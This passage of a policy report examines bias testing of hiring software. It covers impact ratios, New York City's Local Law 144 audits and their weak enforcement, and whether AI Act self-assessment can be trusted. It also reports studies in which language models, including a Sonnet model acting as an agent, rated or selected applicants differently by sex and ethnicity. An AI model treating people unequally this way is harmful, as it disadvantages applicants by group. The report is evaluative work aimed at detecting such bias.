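The choice of comparison group also matters. The standard impact ratio uses the group with the highest selection rate, whereas *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) divides the rate of a disadvantaged group by that of a privileged one, which somebody has to name beforehand. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) shows how much the choice of group can affect results. It examined methods that correct an early warning system's predictions in favour of a disadvantaged group, originally defined as the smallest one. Redefining it as the group with the lowest rate of positive predictions reversed which residents, domestic or international, counted as disadvantaged. One method changed 706 predictions under the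 old definition and none under the new one.

The provider also selects the test data, the period they cover and the version of the model. Each choice may be reasonable by itself, but a provider that makes many comparisons and publishes only the favourable ones can give a false impression even if every published figure is correct. A reader who sees one good result can't tell whether it was the only result or the best of thirty.

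The best protection against selective reporting is to set the groups, cut-off and data before the test, as well as the metrics and thresholds that Article 9 covers, and then report every result. The Act's requirement to file all signed test reports helps an authority check this later. But under internal control, no outsider sees the plan before the test.

### Testing language models for bias

Many hiring tools now use a language model to read CVs. The usual test for bias compares paired CVs, as in the earlier example with Turkish names. Social scientists call this a correspondence experiment and have used it on human employers for at least fifty years.

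Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for every combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and randomly assigned each applicant one of three similar Texas universities. They then asked eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to rate the applicants. They had first checked that the signals worked by asking the models to state each applicant's sex and ethnic group, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

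The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. For GPT-3.5, this pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. All eight models are long out of date, and other studies from the same period found gaps in the opposite direction. The results are therefore a poor guide to any current hiring tool, but the disagreement between studies is a good reason for a company to test its own model on its own task.

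Hiding names and pronouns made little difference to the impact ratios for real applicants. Enough proxies remained for software to predict sex and ethnic group quite accurately.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests language models acting as agents, which make decisions as well as give scores. One of its 34 impact ratios fell below 0.80. It came from a hiring test in which a Sonnet model selected 50.0% of applicants with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of black women, a ratio of 0.774. The gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it was probably not just noise. But the test used only 24 invented profiles, chosen by its designers for the purpose, and the paper presents the result as a reason to investigate further rather than as a finding about a real product.

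### Disparities outside the usual tests

Most bias tests of language models concern hiring, criminal justice and other decisions with obvious consequences. Alexander and colleagues looked at everyday life instead. They took activities from a US survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a situation with two reasonable options for each activity. They then had a model play people of different backgrounds, with 20 characters from each group.

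Alexander and colleagues found 506 situations with a statistically significant difference by race, gender identity or political views. In one, only 25% of very conservative characters filled in the census online, compared with all characters with other political views. Non-binary characters repeatedly chose the more private option, such as waiting for an enclosed service window. In nearly half of the situations, all 20 characters from at least one group made the same choice, which is far more uniform than real people are likely to be.

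Some of the 506 differences may be due to chance, because the researchers were searching for them. If a situation produced no clear difference, the model could replace it up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% level, chance alone would produce a "significant" result in up to 19% of cases. Still, most of the differences are probably real features of the models. The researchers repeated 306 of the situations with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices differed in the same direction in 93% and 94% of them.

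These small differences could add up when an agent makes many decisions for the same person. The researchers describe an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. It might text a plumber rather than ask for a written estimate, and speak to an officer rather than open a numbered case, leaving the user with fewer records for a later complaint. The study did not test this on agents in real use, which may have to infer a person's background rather than receive it in their instructions.

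A CV-ranking tool that also answers applicants' questions or decides whom to remind about a missing document could help some groups more than others before it ranks anybody. An impact ratio calculated from completed applications would not include the people who gave up because nobody reminded them.

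## What happened under New York City's bias audit law

New York City was the first place to require employers to have commercial hiring software tested for bias and to publish the results. It has enforced its law, Local Law 144 of 2021, since July 2023. The law differs from the AI Act in important ways, but it offers several years of evidence on how companies and authorities handle impact ratios.

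### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers automated employment decision tools. These are programs based on machine learning, statistics or similar techniques that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer or employment agency that uses such a tool has three duties:

- It has an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year.
- It publishes a summary of the latest audit on its website.
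- It notifies candidates that it will use the tool, and tells them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, ethnic group and combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.40 as long as it publishes the figure, although a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination.

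The duties fall on the employer, the deployer in EU terms, because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. An employer that rents the CV-ranking tool must therefore arrange an audit of software it did not build. Lawmakers hoped that publicity would let job seekers avoid employers with biased tools and lead employers to look for fairer tools.

### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined whether job seekers could find this information. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked everything the students found, and employers received emails asking whether the search had missed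 anything.

| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Some employers had put the information in their website's footer, and others had put it in a list of frequently asked questions. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audit reports actually were.

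The search probably missed some notices, because the students did not apply for jobs and the law lets employers send the notice directly to applicants. It also took place only four months after enforcement began, when few firms offered bias audits.

### Why a missing audit proves little

The 95% of employers in the study that had no published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some might not use a hiring tool, or might have concluded that the law does not cover the one they use. Others might be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

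The city's rules make it easy for employers to fall outside the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. An employer that invites whoever scores highest on a CV-ranking tool therefore needs an audit, while another using the same tool does not if it says that it gives the score and the cover letter equal weight. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that claim.

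Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (NYSSCPA, 2024), an article from the state's society of accountants, reports that Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring tools, heard the same from many employers. Those employers said their tool did not entirely replace human judgement, which misstates the test, since the law also covers tools that substantially assist a decision. But some of the 23 were probably right, and if so, the low numbers partly reflect a narrow law rather than widespread disobedience. One employer had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs to comply.

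Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.80 could help the plaintiff. In a companion study, several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.80, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the Cornell study were that low. This pattern would be expected if employers withheld bad results, but the researchers could not prove that they did.

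### What the published audits are based on

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. At least one ratio was below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. That figure overstates the problem, because a full audit has up to 23 ratios (two sexes, seven ethnic groups and 14 combinations), and small groups often fall below 0.80 by chance. No comparison by sex alone produced a ratio below 0.80.

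The figure also counts in the law's favour, because dozens of companies published potentially embarrassing results about tools whose effects the public previously could not see, and the study would have been impossible without those reports.

The reports are less useful as evidence about a particular employer. An auditor may use historical data from the tool's actual use, including data pooled from several employers, or "test data" if there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit. The rules define test data only as data that are not historical. About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The source was unclear in the rest.

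Some of the test data were worthless, and in one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. On average, random scores don't differ between groups, so the CV-ranking tool would do well in such an audit even if it rejected everyone with a Turkish name.

Pooled data cause a different problem, because employers set different cut-off scores and a pooled ratio can hide one employer's bad result among the good results of others. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report, and the rules allow an audit that uses little or none of that employer's data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different companies. Pooling may explain some of these matches, but they could not establish the reason in every case.

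The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but must rely on what the client or software vendor supplies. Neither the employer nor its auditor normally has direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. An auditor who receives a spreadsheet of 10,000 applicants can recalculate every ratio in it, but may have no way to discover that the client left out 500 people. Auditors interviewed for earlier research said they had difficulty getting the data they needed, and worried that less scrupulous companies would pick favourable data.

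In 62% of the audits, the researchers also could not identify which job the employer used the tool for. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier figures.

### People missing from the ratios

In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnic group of some applicants was unknown, and the ratios left those people out. In several audits they outnumbered the applicants whose group was known.

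Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants of unknown origin could change a group's selection rate. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants of unknown origin all belong to it. Its true selection rate then lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). In the earlier example, the CV-ranking tool shortlisted 200 of 800 applicants from group B, and group A's rate was 30%. If another 200 applicants did not state their origin and all belonged to group B, its rate would be between 20% (200/1,000) and 40% (400/1,000). The impact ratio could then be between 0.67 and 1.33, instead of the reported 0.83.

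On this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.80. The calculation assumes that the unknown applicants all come from one group, which will rarely be true. If they were distributed like the known applicants, the share would fall to 28%. This uncertainty adds to sampling error, and a larger sample will not reduce it if the same proportion of people leave the question blank.

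The rules also let auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. In the Cornell study, this exclusion removed 20% of all ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

A percentage cutoff is a poor way to identify groups that are too small to analyze. Among 500 applicants, a group of 12 is above the limit and gets a ratio, although 12 people provide almost no evidence. Among 100,000 applicants, the auditor may omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. A minimum number of people would work better, as would publishing every ratio with its confidence interval.

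### Why the median score can mislead

For tools that score applicants, such as the CV-ranking tool, the city requires auditors to calculate a "scoring rate", which is the share of each group that scores above the median score for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates the impact ratios from these rates.

With invented figures for two groups of 1,000 applicants, the result could look like this:

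| What the auditor counts | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above the median | 520 | 480 | 0.92 |
| The 120 highest scores | 80 | 40 | 0.50 |

An employer that interviews only the top 120 would still publish the high figure of 0.92, although its applicants from group B have half the chance of an interview. This is because the median describes the middle of the ranking, while an employer with 2,000 applicants for a few jobs chooses from the top.

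One advantage of the median is that nobody can choose it to make the tool look better. A better rule would require the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses and at several others. At least one published report gave results for more than one cut-off.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly deals with matters such as unfair pricing and workers' rights. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination. The department had been given no new resources to enforce the law when it passed, and had received few complaints since.

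The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

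These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had published the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 possible breaches. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from these lists. The comparison therefore shows how poorly the department reviewed published documents, and leaves out every employer that published nothing.

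The department had a formal workbook for investigations and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when it judged these cases. It mainly waited for complaints, and it received two in the two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news report.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers complied, especially since a rejected applicant may not know that the employer used a tool.

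The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more technical advice. But it refused to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative, though Wright and colleagues had thought it gave the department no such powers.

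### What changed in 2026

The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. According to a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. The note advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. This makes action under Local Law 144 more likely, although the department must divide its attention between hiring tools and hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

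The core duties stayed the same. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described a yearly audit, a published summary and a notice. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but did not change employers' duties. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The bill was in committee at the time.

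Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own rules, which start in October 2027, but left out the compulsory audit. Employers there will have to give applicants and employees written notice. Cunningham and Witt explain that courts may consider bias tests when judging a discrimination claim. That gives employers some reason to test their tools, whereas in New York a published test mainly exposes them to claims.

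### Which lessons apply to the EU

The problem of scope partly carries over to the EU. Authorities there will have a register of the systems whose providers claim an exception, and under the Commission's draft guidance, human review would not exempt a system. But a provider that decides its product falls outside Annex III altogether doesn't register it, so outsiders will know as little about that company as the Cornell students knew about an employer with no audit on its website.

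EU providers will also have much the same freedom to choose data and measures, at least until the standard on bias is ready. They must explain their choices in the technical documentation, in more detail than New York requires, but the public cannot read it. Researchers found the random scores and the missing applicants because New York's audits were public. Under internal control, only an authority could find such problems, and the city's own review of the 32 companies is a reason for caution about relying on authorities alone. EU market surveillance authorities have much stronger powers than the city, but they will need staff who can recognise a bad test.

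Outside auditors carry out New York's bias audits, so the city's experience provides little evidence of how honestly companies assess themselves. The auditors' main difficulty is poor access to data. A provider assessing its own system should have less trouble with this, because it has its own test records and usually knows how it built the system, but it lacks an outside auditor's independence.

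A New York audit can use the records of real applicants, but an EU provider also has to assess a new tool before anyone has used it to hire, so it will have to rely on old applications or artificial ones. Artificial data produced some of New York's worst audits. Many American employers already have to report the sex and ethnic group of their staff to a federal agency, yet most of their audits had gaps. Data on ethnic origin may be even scarcer in the EU, where the law restricts their use.

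## How far self-assessment can be trusted

New York's bias auditors are more independent than a provider's own staff, but they see less. Access and independence are two of the four questions on which an assessment can fail:

- Does the assessor know enough to recognise a bad test?
- Can the assessor see the data, the system and the records of its development?
- Can the assessor fail the system without losing by it?
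- Can somebody else check the assessor's work?

No existing arrangement does well on all four:

| | Provider's own staff (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) | New York bias auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The law sets no requirement | A national authority examines it first | The law requires no licence |
| Access | Complete | The file and data, and the model as a last resort | Whatever the client or vendor supplies |
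| Independence | None | No stake in the provider, but the provider pays | No stake in the client, but the client pays |
| Check on the work | An authority may request the file | Public bodies supervise the assessor | Anyone can read a published summary |

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) treats an evaluation by an outside contractor as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. For example, a consultant's check of a CV-ranking tool would count as self-assessment if the consultant hoped to sell the tool's maker further advice. Cen and Alur use a stricter definition, reserving the term "third-party" for auditors whom the company does not hire, so a notified body that the provider pays would not qualify.

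### The case for self-assessment

The company's engineers know which CVs they discarded from the training data and which early version had trouble with two-column layouts. An outside assessor might need weeks to learn this, or might never think to ask. The engineers can also repeat their tests each time they retrain the tool.

Lam and colleagues favour having the company run the tests and an outside auditor examine the evidence. This is cheaper than having the auditor test everything, and they argue that auditors who run tests themselves may not judge them impartially. They concede that testing by the auditor protects better against rubber-stamping. The researchers are affiliated with an audit firm, BABL AI, and have used their framework in its New York audits, so they have both experience with the method and a commercial interest in it.

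Another reason for allowing self-assessment is that few notified bodies are ready, so compulsory outside assessment would probably mean long queues or hasty work. As an invented example, if the EU had 5,000 systems with listed uses and each took an outside assessor 20 working days, the total would be 100,000 days, or a year's work for about 450 people. Outside assessment would also cost more, and a fee that a large software company can easily afford could keep a start-up out of the market.

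Supporters can also point to legal liability, since a named person signs the declaration of conformity and the company faces a fine if the declaration is false. But the fine deters a company only if the company thinks it is likely enough to have to pay. Suppose a small provider could earn €100,000 by skipping half of its tests and launching three months early, and the maximum fine is €600,000. The fine outweighs the gain only if the company sees more than a one-in-six chance of having to pay it. If authorities examine one provider in 50 and notice half of the faults, the chance is one in 100.

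Reputation, lawsuits and ordinary honesty also restrain companies, so the calculation overstates the temptation. Still, liability and inspection seem to work best together. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the probability of an audit was reasonably high.

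### The case against it

The provider of the CV-ranking tool chooses the test data, the metric and the threshold, and it earns money only if the tool passes. It can get a favourable result without lying, because a team that believes in its product may stop testing once the results look good, and may examine a bad result much more closely than a good one. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests, and employees who assess their own work are more involved than an outside auditor.

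Mistakes are also likely to stay hidden, because the technical documentation is not public and Annex VI does not provide for periodic outside audits. Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the AI Act can complain to an authority. But a rejected job applicant will rarely have such grounds, because she knows only that she did not get an interview, and most people who apply to a good employer don't get one even when the employer's tool is fair.

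Like self-assessments, most algorithm audits remain unpublished, according to Lam and colleagues, often because the client has insisted on confidentiality.

There is not yet a collection of mandatory Annex VI assessments to study, so nobody can measure how honest or thorough they are. The closest evidence comes from products, aircraft, factories and public agencies, which all differ from hiring tools in ways that affect what the evidence can prove.

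### Inspections of CE-marked products

Many makers of toys and electronics already assess their own products and affix the CE mark. In December 2017 the European Commission reported how many inspected products broke EU rules on safety or consumer information: 32% of toys, 40% of personal protective equipment such as helmets, 47% of construction products and 58% of electronics.

These high rates do not measure the share of products on sale that are unsafe, because inspectors focus on products they expect to have problems, and a missing address on the packaging can count as a breach. The Commission also had a reason to stress the problem, since it was proposing stricter market surveillance at the time.

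The figures are even less suitable for comparing self-assessment with outside assessment. Protective equipment has to go through a notified body unless the risks are minimal, yet it had a higher failure rate than toys, which their makers can often assess alone. A fair comparison would need random samples of similar products from both routes. The inspections do show that many products carry the mark without meeting its requirements, and that authorities find such products when they check.

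Toys are easier to inspect than the CV-ranking tool. An inspector can buy a toy in a shop without telling the manufacturer and check its parts with a gauge. To test the CV-ranking tool, an inspector needs an account from the provider or an employer, several hundred suitable CVs and a way to judge the rankings.

### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. Boeing pays the employees who check its designs on the FAA's behalf. Two of the company's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent false readings to software called MCAS, which then repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two, and most pilots did not know the software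 existed.

The authorised employees had the knowledge and the access that supporters of self-assessment value. The US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, describes what they did with it:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four authorised employees knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
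- In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan not to present MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that doing so would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and about false sensor readings. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the employee did not pass them on.

Boeing surveyed its authorised employees in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

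The regulator, the FAA, also failed. It did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. In several cases, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. In a later survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded said the agency delegated too much.

According to the House Transportation Committee, not all of the employees' omissions broke the rules. Good Morning America quoted the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying that the problem with the aircraft was that "it was compliant and not safe". Better enforcement of the same procedure might therefore not have caught the fault either.

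Democratic staff wrote the report, and an investigation of two crashes is weak evidence about the many aircraft that manufacturers helped to certify without incident. Flying became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, when the FAA already relied on delegation. The case does not prove that delegation generally fails, but it weakens the argument that the people who know a system best should assess it. Some of those people knew of the danger, but Boeing did not deal with it properly, and the committee found no evidence that they warned the FAA.

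Internal control under the AI Act is looser than the arrangement at Boeing. The FAA issued the certificate itself, and the authorised employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. An engineer who assesses the CV-ranking tool represents only the company. The tool's failures are also harder to notice. After the crashes, investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records, but nobody investigates when a tool passes over a few hundred applicants.

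### Breast implants approved with a notified body

An outside assessor may not catch a determined fraud, as the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows. For years, PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received the implants by 2010, when French authorities discovered the fraud and took the implants off the market. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

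EU law required a notified body to assess these implants, and PIP had hired one of the best known, TÜV Rheinland. It examined the implants' design file and audited the company's quality management system. Between 1998 and 2008 its auditors visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. They never tested the implants or inspected the company's business records.

A German woman who had received the implants sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not generally oblige a notified body to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. The body had to act only if there were signs that a device might not comply, and PIP was careful not to give any.

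The assessor in this case was competent and, on paper, independent, but it had access only to what the manufacturer had prepared for it. EU law on medical devices has since required notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples during them.

The same deception would be easier with software. A dishonest provider could send the assessor a corrected version of its tool and sell employers another. Annex VII gives a notified body enough power to catch this, but it would have to test the version employers use as well as the one it receives. Under internal control, the provider could declare the tool compliant without any outside assessment.

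### The Gujarat experiment

TÜV Rheinland worked for a client that had chosen and paid it. A single case cannot show whether this made its auditors less curious. Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of such arrangements in an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed a qualified team, had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

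The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They assigned 233 plants at random to a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 in the ordinary one:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
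| Re-checks that could affect the auditor | None | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

For the re-checks, engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Late in the second year they also re-checked a sample of ordinary plants, without telling those plants' auditors in advance. These re-checks showed the researchers how often ordinary audits were false.

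Ordinary auditors reported pollution levels that were on average 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) below the re-check. Many of their false readings fell just under the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than an improbably clean result. The reform raised reported pollution by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing 50% to 70% of the gap.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose and paid them. Some worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in the second year, and the effect persisted when the researchers compared each firm with itself. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

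The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, partly because the regulator acted on the more accurate reports. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers introduced all the changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody re-checked the readings, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor. Re-checks alone would do little if plants could still pick auditors with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to cover the work.

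They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. One difficulty in applying them to AI is that the false reports came from outside auditors. The experiment is therefore evidence against letting a company choose and pay its assessor, but only indirect evidence about self-assessment. Still, a company's own employees probably feel at least as much pressure as auditors it could dismiss.

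The other difficulty is measurement, because a regulator can reward accuracy only where there is a right answer to compare with. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and two reviewers of the CV-ranking tool could likewise agree on an impact ratio. The reviewers might still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### New York agencies that list their own AI tools

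Factories and aircraft makers earn money from a favourable report. Public agencies that declare which AI tools they use have less to gain, so gaps in their declarations probably have other causes as well.

A 2022 New York City law requires agencies to report each year the algorithmic tools that affect the public. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) lists 31 tools at 11 agencies for 2022 and 86 at 19 agencies for 2025. The city's technology office presented the latest total as a record, but the list cannot show whether agencies were using more AI or had become better at reporting it.

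On 27 August 2026 the State Comptroller published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of the city's AI governance. It is separate from the audit of the hiring law. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially implemented each of the three earlier recommendations. As of April, agencies were still not reporting their AI tools clearly to the technology office or the public, and there was no agreement on what counts as AI. The technology office had also not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

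New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to evaluate the tools and handle public complaints. The office was due by June, but by late August the city had announced little beyond budgeting for six positions.

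*New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that New York State's list of AI that could directly affect the public contained only 19 programs, declared by 13 of roughly 100 state agencies. The motor vehicle department listed a translation tool but left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010. The state police were not on the list, although contract records show that they use an AI service that monitors threats. The state had not independently validated any of the entries, and its technology director told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be".

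Some agencies may have had permission to withhold a tool for security or privacy reasons. Others may have misunderstood the rules, which one policy expert described to Zou as ambiguous. The expert thought the federal inventory worked better because federal agencies must ask whether a tool could harm people's rights, health or safety, and their answers go through several stages of review. This suggests that clearer criteria would fix part of the problem even if the same agencies did the reporting.

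One entry covers Eightfold, a platform the state's Labor Department uses to match jobseekers with vacancies. Eightfold faces a lawsuit alleging illegal screening. The department said it had completed a risk assessment to ensure that the platform complied with state policy. Guidelines updated in June leave such assessments largely to the agencies and no longer require the Labor Department to conduct them with the state's technology office.

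Listing a tool is far simpler than assessing its conformity, so these gaps do not predict how many Annex VI assessments will be wrong. But providers in the EU also decide for themselves whether their systems belong on the high-risk list, and an authority can hardly check a system it does not know exists.

### Remedies and what they cost

Lawmakers could keep self-assessment and make it easier to check, or they could require outside assessors and change who selects and pays them. For the CV-ranking tool, the main options would look like this:

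| Remedy | What would happen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random re-checks | An authority draws the tool by lot and repeats some of its tests | Skilled public staff |
| Assignment by a regulator | The provider pays into a fund, and the regulator picks the assessor | Higher fees, and less choice of specialists |
| Publication | Anyone can read a summary of the assessment | Risk to trade secrets, and more cautious wording |
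| Access for researchers | Universities submit invented CVs and study the rankings | Computing, supervision and possible abuse |
| An accredited in-house assessor | A separate team inside the company does the work | Too expensive for most small providers |

Random re-checks would deter careless assessments and measure how common they are. If an authority picked 100 systems at random from the EU database and found serious faults in 20 of their assessments, it could estimate that between about 13% and 29% of assessments of registered systems had such faults. Checks that follow complaints cannot produce this estimate, since nobody knows how typical the complaints are. The sample would also exclude systems missing from the database, so authorities would have to look for those separately.

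The authority also cannot repeat the provider's bias tests if the provider has had to delete the ethnic data they used. It would have to make do with new tests on paired CVs.

Having a regulator assign assessors has the best experimental support, but the fee in Gujarat was almost twice the ordinary price. Much of the difference paid for measurements that auditors should have been taking anyway. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States had created an oversight body for financial auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to clients, but companies still chose and paid their auditors. Congress also considered making companies change auditors regularly. Gujarat already had such a rule, but 29% of readings from its ordinary audits were still falsely reported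 as within the limit.

For AI, the greatest obstacle to assigning assessors at random is the shortage of them. A regulator with only three qualified bodies to choose from cannot usefully assign them at random, and might have to send an expert in face recognition to examine a hiring tool. The AI Act already goes some way in this direction for the few systems whose testing the Commission entrusts to notified bodies, but the provider still pays the assessor directly.

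Publishing the assessment is the least expensive safeguard. Lam and colleagues want auditors to disclose, for every audit, the criteria they used and at least enough information for readers to understand whether the system complies. They worry about what the accounting scholar Michael Power called a "regress of mistrust", in which people stop trusting the company, rely on its auditor, and then need somebody to audit the auditor. If readers can see how an assessor reached a verdict, they depend less on the assessor's reputation.

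New York's experience with withheld audits suggests that publication has to be compulsory and easy to verify. Verification should be easier in the EU, because its database will list most high-risk systems by name. If each entry had to include a summary of the test results, a missing summary would be obvious. Companies might respond by testing less or writing more vaguely, so the law would also have to specify which figures to report.

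Researchers can learn a good deal without seeing a company's code. Cen and Alur recommend that every auditor have at least black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs of their choice and observe the outputs. This access protects trade secrets, works the same way for different systems, and yields evidence that the auditor can attribute to the system. A university could send the same 1,000 CVs to ten competing tools and publish a comparison, but it could not find out why a tool behaves as it does or whether its developers followed good practice.

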